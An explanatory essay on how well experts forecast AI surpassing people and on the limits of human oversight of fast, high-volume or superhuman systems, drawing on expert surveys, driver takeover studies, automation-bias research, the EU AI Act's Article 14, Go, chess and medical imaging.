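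When DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in January 2016, AI researcher Victoria Krakovna said that many experts had not expected a program to beat professional Go players within a decade, according to Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016). A decade was a reasonable extrapolation from the programs of 2014, but AlphaGo's neural networks brought faster progress than that trend predicted.

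Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, correctly predicted in 2007 that a champion-level Go machine would be possible within ten years. But he expected it to use Deep Blue's brute-force search, so he was partly lucky to get the date right.

### The expert surveys

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The survey ran in May and June 2016, after Lee's defeat, so its Go milestone limited how much the AI could train. The AI had to "defeat the best Go players" while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". Respondents were told in a note that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee perhaps 50,000 in his life.

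The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 17.6 years, or by about 2034. It measures how efficiently researchers expected programs to learn and doesn't show whether they foresaw AlphaGo. The forecast came from only 42 people, and the result depends on how the question was worded. Levermore (2023) reports a median of 8.5 years among those who named a year for a given probability, instead of a probability for a given year.

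The forecasts for other milestones were wrong in both directions.

| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play better than the best people on new levels of Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019, though not in a tournament |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | Mid-2022 | Not met by February 2023 |
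| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Met in 2025 |

Levermore made the 2023 judgements. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student scored 90. The researchers had also expected that AI would not routinely produce publishable theorems until about 2060. AI has since proved some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics.

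The early results looked better when taken together. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met by February 2023, and that the experts had expected about 9 by then. Scott Alexander reached a similar verdict, "just right", in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

Predicting how many milestones will be met is easier than predicting which will come first. Levermore measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. The experts scored 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. But giving all 32 milestones the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have scored 0.22, so the experts' views about individual milestones added very little, although Levermore thinks that rounding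 their forecasts made them look worse than they were.

Later surveys give more reason for doubt. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report surveys from 2022 and 2023, the second with 2,778 respondents. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date for an even chance barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then jumped to 2047 a year later. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put it 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. When asked when every job would be automated, which is nearly the same question, researchers answered 2116.

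According to a comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the 2022 respondents expected some milestones to take five years, but ChatGPT met them within months. The surveys are decent evidence of what researchers believed, but a forecaster should not rely on any single year in them.

### What the early domains had in common

Domains where machines passed people early tend to have a clear score, fast feedback, easy simulation or plentiful data, and stable rules. Epstein (1999) makes part of this point in *Game Playing*, noting that the unambiguous rules of games make playing to win a well-defined problem.

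| Domain | Clear score | Fast feedback | Simulation or data | Stable rules | Machine better than the best people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Unlimited self-play | Yes | Yes |
| Hurricane tracks | Yes | Within days | Decades of records | Yes | Yes, two to four days ahead |
| Holding shares for a year | Yes, but noisy | No | One market history | No | Not shown |
| Grid emergencies | Disputed | In simulation | Good simulators, few real cases | Physics yes, equipment no | Not tested |

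Investing has the clearest score of all, profit, but profit reflects luck as well as skill. An investor may need decades of results to tell the two apart, while a Go program can play millions of games and learns after each one whether it won. The rules of investing also change, because rivals copy whatever works. The Medallion fund fits the list better because its many short trades give it much faster feedback.

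Grid emergencies fit the list badly for a different reason. Relays act faster than any operator, but they don't learn, and the list explains only learned skills, such as choosing how to reroute power. Programs that learn to reroute power have a simulator that takes little compute to run, but no undisputed score. They haven't been properly compared with operators, so the grid isn't yet evidence for or against the list.

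The list also gives little information about timing. Go had a clear score, fast feedback and stable rules in 1968, and a computer could already simulate it, but programs took almost another half a century to beat a professional. They lacked a way to judge positions and enough computing power to learn one. Some of the early successes in games also reflect decades of extra effort, because researchers chose games partly for being easy to score.

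Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The result for text generation seems to contradict the list, because nobody can score an essay exactly. Language models probably advanced quickly because they first train on a different task, predicting the next word in existing text, which has an exact score and a vast supply of examples. A forecaster should therefore look for these features in the task a system can train on, as well as in the job it will do.

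### From narrow success to general ability

Deep Blue could only play chess. Schaeffer and his co-authors wrote in 2014 that all the strong game programs were "idiot savants", and that no approach to learning arbitrary games had really worked. Epstein points out that human players also learn, plan, allocate resources and combine several kinds of knowledge. On this view, even many wins at games like chess or Go are weak evidence of how well machines would do jobs with vague goals and slow feedback.

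The opposing view is that methods can carry over to new tasks even when the programs built with them can't. AlphaZero learned three games with one method, and developers have since used reinforcement learning to train general-purpose models in mathematics and programming. Grace and colleagues also argue that although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, long-run progress in many technologies has been impressively regular, including AI performance in games and computer vision.

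Recent results on FrontierMath strengthen the second view. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark's hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version that month. The two scores aren't quite comparable because of the revision, but it can't explain a rise of that size. Epoch AI held its competition for human teams before this tier existed, so there is no human score from it for comparison. The rise took 14 months, a little less than AlphaGo took to go from beating Fan Hui to beating Ke Jie, and unlike AlphaGo, these models also write, program and answer questions.

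Sceptics can reply that mathematics has most of the features that favour AI, since a computer can check an answer at once and the rules never change. GPT-6 Astra failed to beat the Chinese market in Qian and colleagues' stock-picking test.

Forecasters had done reasonably well over short periods. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue growth. In November 2026 several forecasters shortened their longer-range forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. The AI Futures Project, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027,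 barring a deliberate slowdown. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

Other forecasters changed their views less. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). Forecasters disagree partly about how much AI research resembles mathematics. Many tasks in AI research have a quick, clear score, such as how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts text, but it may take years to learn whether a decision about which line of research to pursue was right.

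## Supervising systems that act too fast and too often to check

Machines that outperform experts still make mistakes, and companies and regulators usually expect a person to catch them. But a system can cause harm before anyone can intervene, or make more decisions than the staff can check. Hiring more people helps with volume but not with speed. For example, more staff could check a program that reads a great many mammograms, because patients can wait days for their results. A grid relay may act only once a year, but it has to do so within a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to intervene. Decisions about card payments are both too fast and too numerous for people to check.

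### How long a person needs to intervene

Someone who intervenes has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and then do it.

| Stage | Measured time | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | About 0.2 seconds | Pressing a button when an expected light comes on |
| Understanding | Up to 4.5 seconds | Taking over from a self-driving car in a simulator |
| Deciding | About 0.4 seconds | Extra time to choose among ten buttons instead of one |
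| Acting | About 0.2 seconds | Moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake |

These times add up to about 5 seconds. The longest comes from *Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle Data*. In that study, 20 drivers who had been busy with something else understood the road ahead by the end of a 4.5-second handover. The other times are typical laboratory results for very simple tasks.

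The stages overlap in practice, because drivers often brake or steer before they fully understand the situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed measurements of the total time from the car's request for help to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. If nine drivers take 2 seconds and a tenth takes 9.2, the average is 2.72, but a car that gives everybody 3 seconds won't give the tenth driver enough time.

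Many failures are faster than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars that warned their drivers only about half a second before leaving the lane. Knight Capital's faulty program would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. The Spanish grid collapsed in 27 seconds, but diagnosing a fault in a national grid takes longer than glancing at a road. In Ohio in 2003, people had about an hour but lost most of it because they had not noticed the problem.

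Earlier warnings help only up to a point. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning but most safely with 7, and another in which they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. Liang and colleagues found that results get worse when the warning comes much earlier than the driver needs. Drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

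In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge writes that an operator can shut down a process by hand if it stays safe for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A failure that takes only seconds and gives no warning needs a reliable automatic response. She concludes that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process.

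### A million decisions a day

If a program makes 1,000,000 decisions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking a day's decisions would take about 8,330 hours. That would require about 1,040 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without breaks.

If a program makes a million decisions a day, about ten reviewers can check a random 1% sample. But if one decision in 10,000 is wrong, the program makes 100 errors a day, and the sample contains an average of one of them and none on 37% of days.

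Sampling is more useful for measuring the error rate than for catching errors. If the rate doubles, the sample will contain about two errors a day instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a single day. Over 30 days it will contain about 60 instead of 30, which is clearly more than chance would explain, but by then the program will have made about 6,000 errors.

The same ten people could find more errors by checking the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose half of all errors occur in the 10,000 decisions about which the program is least confident. Reviewers who check only those would see 50 errors a day, but they would miss every mistake made with high confidence, such as KataGo's misjudgement of rings.

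Even the full staff of 1,040 would not catch every error, because each reviewer would check 960 decisions a shift and come across an error only about once in ten shifts. Time pressure makes this worse. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, says in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that the people overseeing systems such as Gmail's spam protection have many cases and a tight schedule.

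### Alternatives to checking everything

| Form of oversight | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action (human in the loop) | Time before every action, and a person who understands it | Plausible errors, once approval becomes routine |
| Watch and interrupt (human on the loop) | A signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones | Harm that happens faster than a person can react |
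| Set limits beforehand | A good idea of what could go wrong, and a quantity to cap | Errors that stay within the limits |
| Install an automatic stop | A measurable trigger, and a safe state to stop in | Harm that does not set off the trigger |
| Audit afterwards | A full record of what the system did | Errors outside the sample, and harm that nobody can undo |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining forms of oversight according to the stakes. If 2,000 of the million decisions are payments above $10,000, two reviewers can approve all of those, and automatic limits can cover the rest. This fits Sarah Breeden's doubt that a person could approve every action of a trading agent, since people would approve only a few.

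Limits have to cap the right quantity. Knight Capital's unwanted orders were small, so a cap on their total size would have stopped most of them, but a cap on the size of each order would have let most through.

An automatic stop works only if stopping is safe. An exchange can pause trading, but an aircraft can't pause in the air, and the Spanish power plants that disconnected to protect themselves helped cause the blackout.

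### Failing attention and automation bias

Rare errors are hard to spot partly because people stop paying attention. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, volunteers missed more signals after the first half-hour, though they still caught most of them. Bainbridge slightly overstates this result in citing it as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. But Mackworth's signals came every few minutes, while the reviewer in the worked example waits ten shifts for an error.

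Making people record what they see does not ensure that they pay attention. Bainbridge notes that they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators in FirstEnergy's Ohio control room took almost an hour and a half to realize that theirs had failed.

Even attentive reviewers may accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it, a tendency known as automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 1999 study of simulated flying in which people with automation cross-checked less and followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

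It is less clear how strong the bias is among professionals doing their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine had paid online pieceworkers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Pieceworkers earn more by hurrying, so they have little reason to question the machine. Studies of experts doing familiar work found much weaker evidence or none. That is reassuring about expertise, but experiments are poor at reproducing the conditions of routine work, where someone may have approved similar decisions a thousand times.

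Better AI may make human supervision worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when given higher-quality AI. The researchers called this "falling asleep at the wheel". *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging answers with an AI that was usually right, and concludes that giving them meaningful assistance is not simple.

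The same thing seems to be happening with AI agents that ask for permission as they work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop reading what they approve. These users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes the tests. Mitchell and colleagues worry that developers may train new models on these careless approvals. Much of their evidence on agents comes from early studies and users' own accounts, so it shows that approval fatigue exists but not how many errors it lets through.

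### The hardest moments with the least practice

Bainbridge's main argument is that automation leaves operators with the work that demands the most skill but gives them little chance to practise it. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which are usually the routine ones. The operator keeps the rest, including taking over when something unexpected goes wrong.

An operator who has only watched a machine for years may control the process like a beginner, overshooting a new setting and correcting repeatedly where an experienced operator would make a few smooth adjustments. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades without use. An operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks a feel for its current state. Bainbridge writes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, which nobody can do in an emergency.

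Automation can also hide a fault while it is still small. Suppose a tank has a slow leak and a controller keeps the level steady by pumping in more water. The display looks normal until the pump reaches its maximum, and then the level falls quickly. The operator takes over late, facing a serious problem without having seen it develop. Bainbridge therefore argues that automatic systems should fail obviously, and should report unusual control actions, such as heavy pumping, as well as unusual results.

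One remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Another is regular practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so this training has to cover general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and propose similar remedies. Developers should build in pauses at important decisions and make it easier for users to see what an agent is doing. Employers should rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and give them work that keeps their skills up. These remedies take time, which is what most companies hope to save by using agents. They also help little with high-frequency trading, where practice can't make a person fast enough.

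### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anybody acts on it.

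Article 14 does not require people to approve every decision made by other high-risk systems. It also does not limit how many decisions one person may supervise or set a minimum time for checking each one.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the first covers certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, and the second covers an exhaustive list of uses in an annex to the Act. The table applies these rules to the systems discussed so far.

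| System | Does Article 14 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Programs that play games | No |
| Fixed-rule relays and governors | No, since they are not AI systems under the Act |
| Grid software that detects anomalies to support decisions on stability or shutdown | Yes, if an officially designated critical operator uses it |
| Forecasts of electricity demand and warnings of power cuts | No, according to the draft |
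| Trading programs | No, although other EU rules apply |
| Detection of card fraud | No |
| Software that reads medical scans | Yes, if it needs an outside assessment as a medical device |
| Hurricane forecasts | Not on the list |

The draft's examples do not include a learned program that reroutes power by itself, but such a program would probably be covered if its failure could endanger people or property.

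A missing warning can contribute to a power cut, as it did in Ohio, so the draft's treatment of warnings is questionable. The European Commission reasons that a warning system is only one precaution among several, and that a false warning does not cause a power cut. Under the draft, grid software that detects anomalies is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it merely gives a human operator something to check. The Commission also says that a developer can't escape the high-risk category simply by adding a human, so the final version needs a clearer distinction.

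Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. It will cover systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

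### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 of them and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and legitimise flawed systems. Suppose a program wrongly rejects many claims for benefits, and a clerk with 30 seconds per case has to confirm each rejection. The program keeps making mistakes, but the agency can now say that a person made every decision and can blame the clerk for the errors.

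Part of this criticism applies to Article 14. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on developers, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. A developer can warn about the bias in the manual, but the employer decides whether a reviewer gets 30 seconds or ten minutes.

There is still a good case for keeping such rules. Mitchell and colleagues, who are as pessimistic as Green about current practice, argue that no test can cover everything an AI agent might do, so somebody has to supervise it while it runs. People at Knight and in Ohio also had time to limit the damage, but they needed working alarms, clear instructions and practice, all of which a rule can require. The Act also has other safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists separate requirements for risk management,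 record keeping, accuracy and robustness, among others.

Green proposes keeping human oversight but requiring agencies to show evidence that it works, and letting the public review that evidence before an agency adopts an algorithm. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control that can fail and therefore needs testing itself.

One such test is to plant known errors among the decisions and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch between 30% and 50% of similar real errors. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find, which may help them stay alert. But Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a machine if somebody artificially makes it fail more often,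 so reviewers should be told afterwards which errors were planted.

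## Can experts judge a machine that is better than they are?

Planting errors to test reviewers works only if somebody knows the right answers. When a machine is better than every expert, a surprising decision may be brilliant or a blunder, and reviewers may be unable to tell which. AlphaGo made both kinds of move in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

### Move 37

The 37th move of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone that AlphaGo placed diagonally next to one of Lee's. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who was at the match, as saying that Go players learn from an early age to play this kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some players thought the person placing its stones had made a mistake. According to a comment on the forum post *what was so great about move 37*, Michael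 Redmond, a top professional commentating on the match, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it to where he thought it belonged.

DeepMind put the chance of a human playing the move at one in 10,000. In another comment on the same post, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, writes that a recent version of KataGo's network assigns it a probability of about 25% before any search. Silver credits the move with winning the game, but Wu reports that stronger programs' evaluations of the position change little around that point, and that they score other moves about equally highly. The experts who thought the move was a mistake were wrong, but letting them veto it would have barely hurt AlphaGo's position.

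The move was hard to judge, even though the sequences that could follow it were fairly simple, because its value depended on whether the resulting shapes would be useful 50 to 100 moves later. Wu doubts that any person or program could determine this by calculation alone, or that anyone could really explain the move in words.

In the fifth game, AlphaGo played another early move that looked wrong. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) suggests that the move could have been creative and effective. But DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake early in that game, probably meaning the same move. How strange a move looked was therefore a poor guide to whether it was good.

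### When the expert disagrees

An expert who disagrees with a machine needs to know which of them is more likely to be right, and whether this case is an exception. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the machine is right 95% of the time and the expert 85%, and their errors are independent.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 80.75% | 4.25% |
| Expert wrong | 14.25% | 0.75% |

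The expert and the machine disagree on 18.5% of questions, and the machine is right in 77% of those disagreements (14.25 / 18.5). An expert who overrides the machine every time they disagree lowers the accuracy from 95% to 85%, which is what the expert would achieve alone. An expert who could always tell which of them was right would raise it to 99.25%.

Real experts fall somewhere in between. If, when they disagree, the expert overrides a share *a* of the machine's wrong answers and a share *b* of its right ones, the accuracy is

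95% + 4.25% × a − 14.25% × b

An expert who overrides 60% of the machine's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones raises the accuracy to 96.1%. If the expert overrides 20% of the right ones instead, the accuracy is 94.7%, which is lower than the machine's alone. To improve on the machine, the expert has to be at least 3.4 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If the machine's accuracy improves to 99%, the expert has to be at least 17.5 times as likely.

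Assuming independent errors overstates how much the expert can help, because questions that are hard for one are often hard for the other. Suppose the machine makes five errors in 100 questions and the expert makes the same mistake on four of them. The machine is then right in 92% of disagreements, and even an expert who knew exactly when to override it would raise accuracy only from 95% to 96%.

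Experts judge a machine better when they have a specific reason to think it is wrong, such as a fact about a patient that it never received. An amateur who knows that the Go program KataGo has a weakness with rings of stones can correctly overrule it in those positions, but should defer to it almost everywhere else.

### Experiments with people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

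People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments show this contrast, with the same design and an equally accurate AI in both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
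| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This fits the hotel reviews, where participants did barely better than chance and so had little basis for overruling the AI. The experiments did not test this hypothesis directly.

In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the average is weak evidence about other arrangements. Only three experiments split the task between people and AI, and their results were slightly positive but could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combinations, because whichever side scored higher alone may have been partly lucky.

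Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never measured how the AI did by itself and so can't show whether adding people improved on its performance.

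Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. This is a correlation across very different experiments, and the researchers hand-checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Still, it is consistent with the arithmetic. A person who takes over a part of the task the AI does badly doesn't have to guess which of the AI's answers are wrong.

### The rise and decline of centaur chess

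In freestyle chess tournaments, players could use any computer help they liked during a game. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* lists eight large ones between 2005 and 2008. Shoresh (2024) writes in *Modeling the Centaur* that the human–machine teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best programs, although the programs were already superhuman. Two amateurs won the first event, ahead of teams that included grandmasters, which suggests that knowing how to use the programs mattered more than playing strength.

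*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes how programs originally calculated tactics while people suggested plans and judged long-term strategy. People had less to add as the programs became stronger.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may usually consult programs, gives some idea of how much less. According to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. An anonymous post in the forum thread *ELO rating* reports that the 33rd championship, which began in 2022, had produced 126 draws and no wins.

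If both sides play almost perfectly, neither can win, whether a person or a program finds the moves, so the many draws in correspondence chess don't prove that the human players contribute nothing. A former highly ranked player argues in *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* that people still look for errors in published openings and compare the suggestions of several programs. A fairer test would be to enter a program without a human partner and see whether it lost more often.

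Shoresh also simulated centaurs by combining the chess program Leela with Maia, which imitates human players. The simulations showed that a team could in principle beat its stronger member, so the weaker player's moves are sometimes better. A real team would still need somebody who could recognise when they are.

### How doctors respond to AI advice

Doctors both reject correct advice from AI and accept wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, an AI program was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the participating radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also overestimated how independent the predictions were from that judgment, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

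Ethan Goh and colleagues found a similar gap in 2024, when they asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. However, the researchers had written its instructions carefully, and someone had already examined the patients and chosen which facts to include. The experiment therefore shows that the doctors made poor use of GPT-4, but not that GPT-4 could run a clinic by itself.

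Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested for the opposite error in 2023. They told 27 radiologists that an AI had rated how suspicious each mammogram was and deliberately made 12 of the 40 ratings wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. They would presumably have done much better without a suggestion, so they were giving up correct opinions. The test was artificial, since nobody's health depended on the answers.

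Despite these errors, AI advice can help doctors. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI support. But telling doctors to trust AI more would reduce the first error and increase the second. To reduce both, doctors need to know when the program tends to be wrong.

### What players have learned from machines

Experts can also narrow the gap by learning from the machine. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by comparing its estimated chance of winning with that of KataGo's preferred move. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017.

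Players also left known sequences earlier in the game and chose much better moves when they did. Before these programs, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' index. Afterwards, it scored only 0.09 points lower.

The professionals had done more than memorise the programs' choices, because moves that differed from KataGo's choice improved too, as did moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has played before. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. Using KataGo to rate the moves also favours players who have adopted its style, though it is a reasonable judge because it beats all of them. Wu thinks the players benefited mainly from fast, consistent feedback on mistakes, and less from any big new strategy.

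Shin Jin-seo's 2026 match against KataGo shows how studying a machine can help a human play against it. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed in Lantz, *go lives*, says that KataGo steered the second game into a very complicated corner sequence that should have been hard for a human. Shin Jin-seo played it perfectly because he had memorised the answers from KataGo itself.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess players ideas from inside the program AlphaZero. They searched its network for patterns of activity behind its plans, and kept those that contained something missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples. They then used each pattern to produce a set of chess puzzles.

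*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 draft by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, gives the puzzle scores of four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700. The grandmasters first solved puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's analysis of them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
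| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages imply 12 to 16 puzzles per player in each test, or a rise from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52 for the whole group. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because no other grandmasters took both tests without seeing the analysis, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program. In the second test, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but did not trust it enough to play it.

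Experts may also have good reasons to decline a machine's strategy. Dharna and colleagues describe a program called Diplodocus that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, and report what Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the game, thought of its strategy. It played Germany with an unusually large navy, which left its border with France exposed. Zijlstra suspects that copying this would improve his average result, but he dislikes the risk of ruining a game he would otherwise have done well in. The choice depends partly on which results are worth having, and higher accuracy doesn't settle that.

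### Skills that fade

Go professionals study with AI but compete without it, whereas doctors may have AI help in most of their work, and their own skills may weaken. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

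Chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop. But the study did not assign patients or doctors at random, so the drop may have come from differences between the two groups of patients or from doctors being busier. It also followed only 19 doctors for a short time, so it can't show whether the loss would grow or whether practice would reverse it. *AutoAnalysis* measures performance on a task, so its results can't show what people can still do later without AI.

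A trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, suggests that the way people use AI affects how much they learn. Nearly a thousand Turkish school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but scored 17% lower on a later exam, taken without it, than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The students were beginners, and an expert who already has a skill may lose it more slowly. Still, the difference between the two chatbots fits what happened in Go, where players choose a move themselves before checking the program's evaluation of it. A doctor whose screen highlights a growth straight away gets much less practice at spotting growths unaided.

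### When checking is easier than doing

The main argument for human review is that people can often check an answer they could not have found. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. A mathematician can follow a proof that a machine found, and a computer can check each step if somebody writes the proof in a formal language. How well this works for other decisions depends on what reviewers can check.

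| Machine's decision | Possible check |
|---|---|
| A forced win in chess | Follow every reply to the end |
| A new route for power | Simulate the flows, including the failure of each line |
| A suspected cancer | Take a biopsy |
| A hurricane's track | Wait a few days |
| A share to hold for a year | Compare returns, which mostly reflect luck |
| Move 37 | None that is short and reliable |

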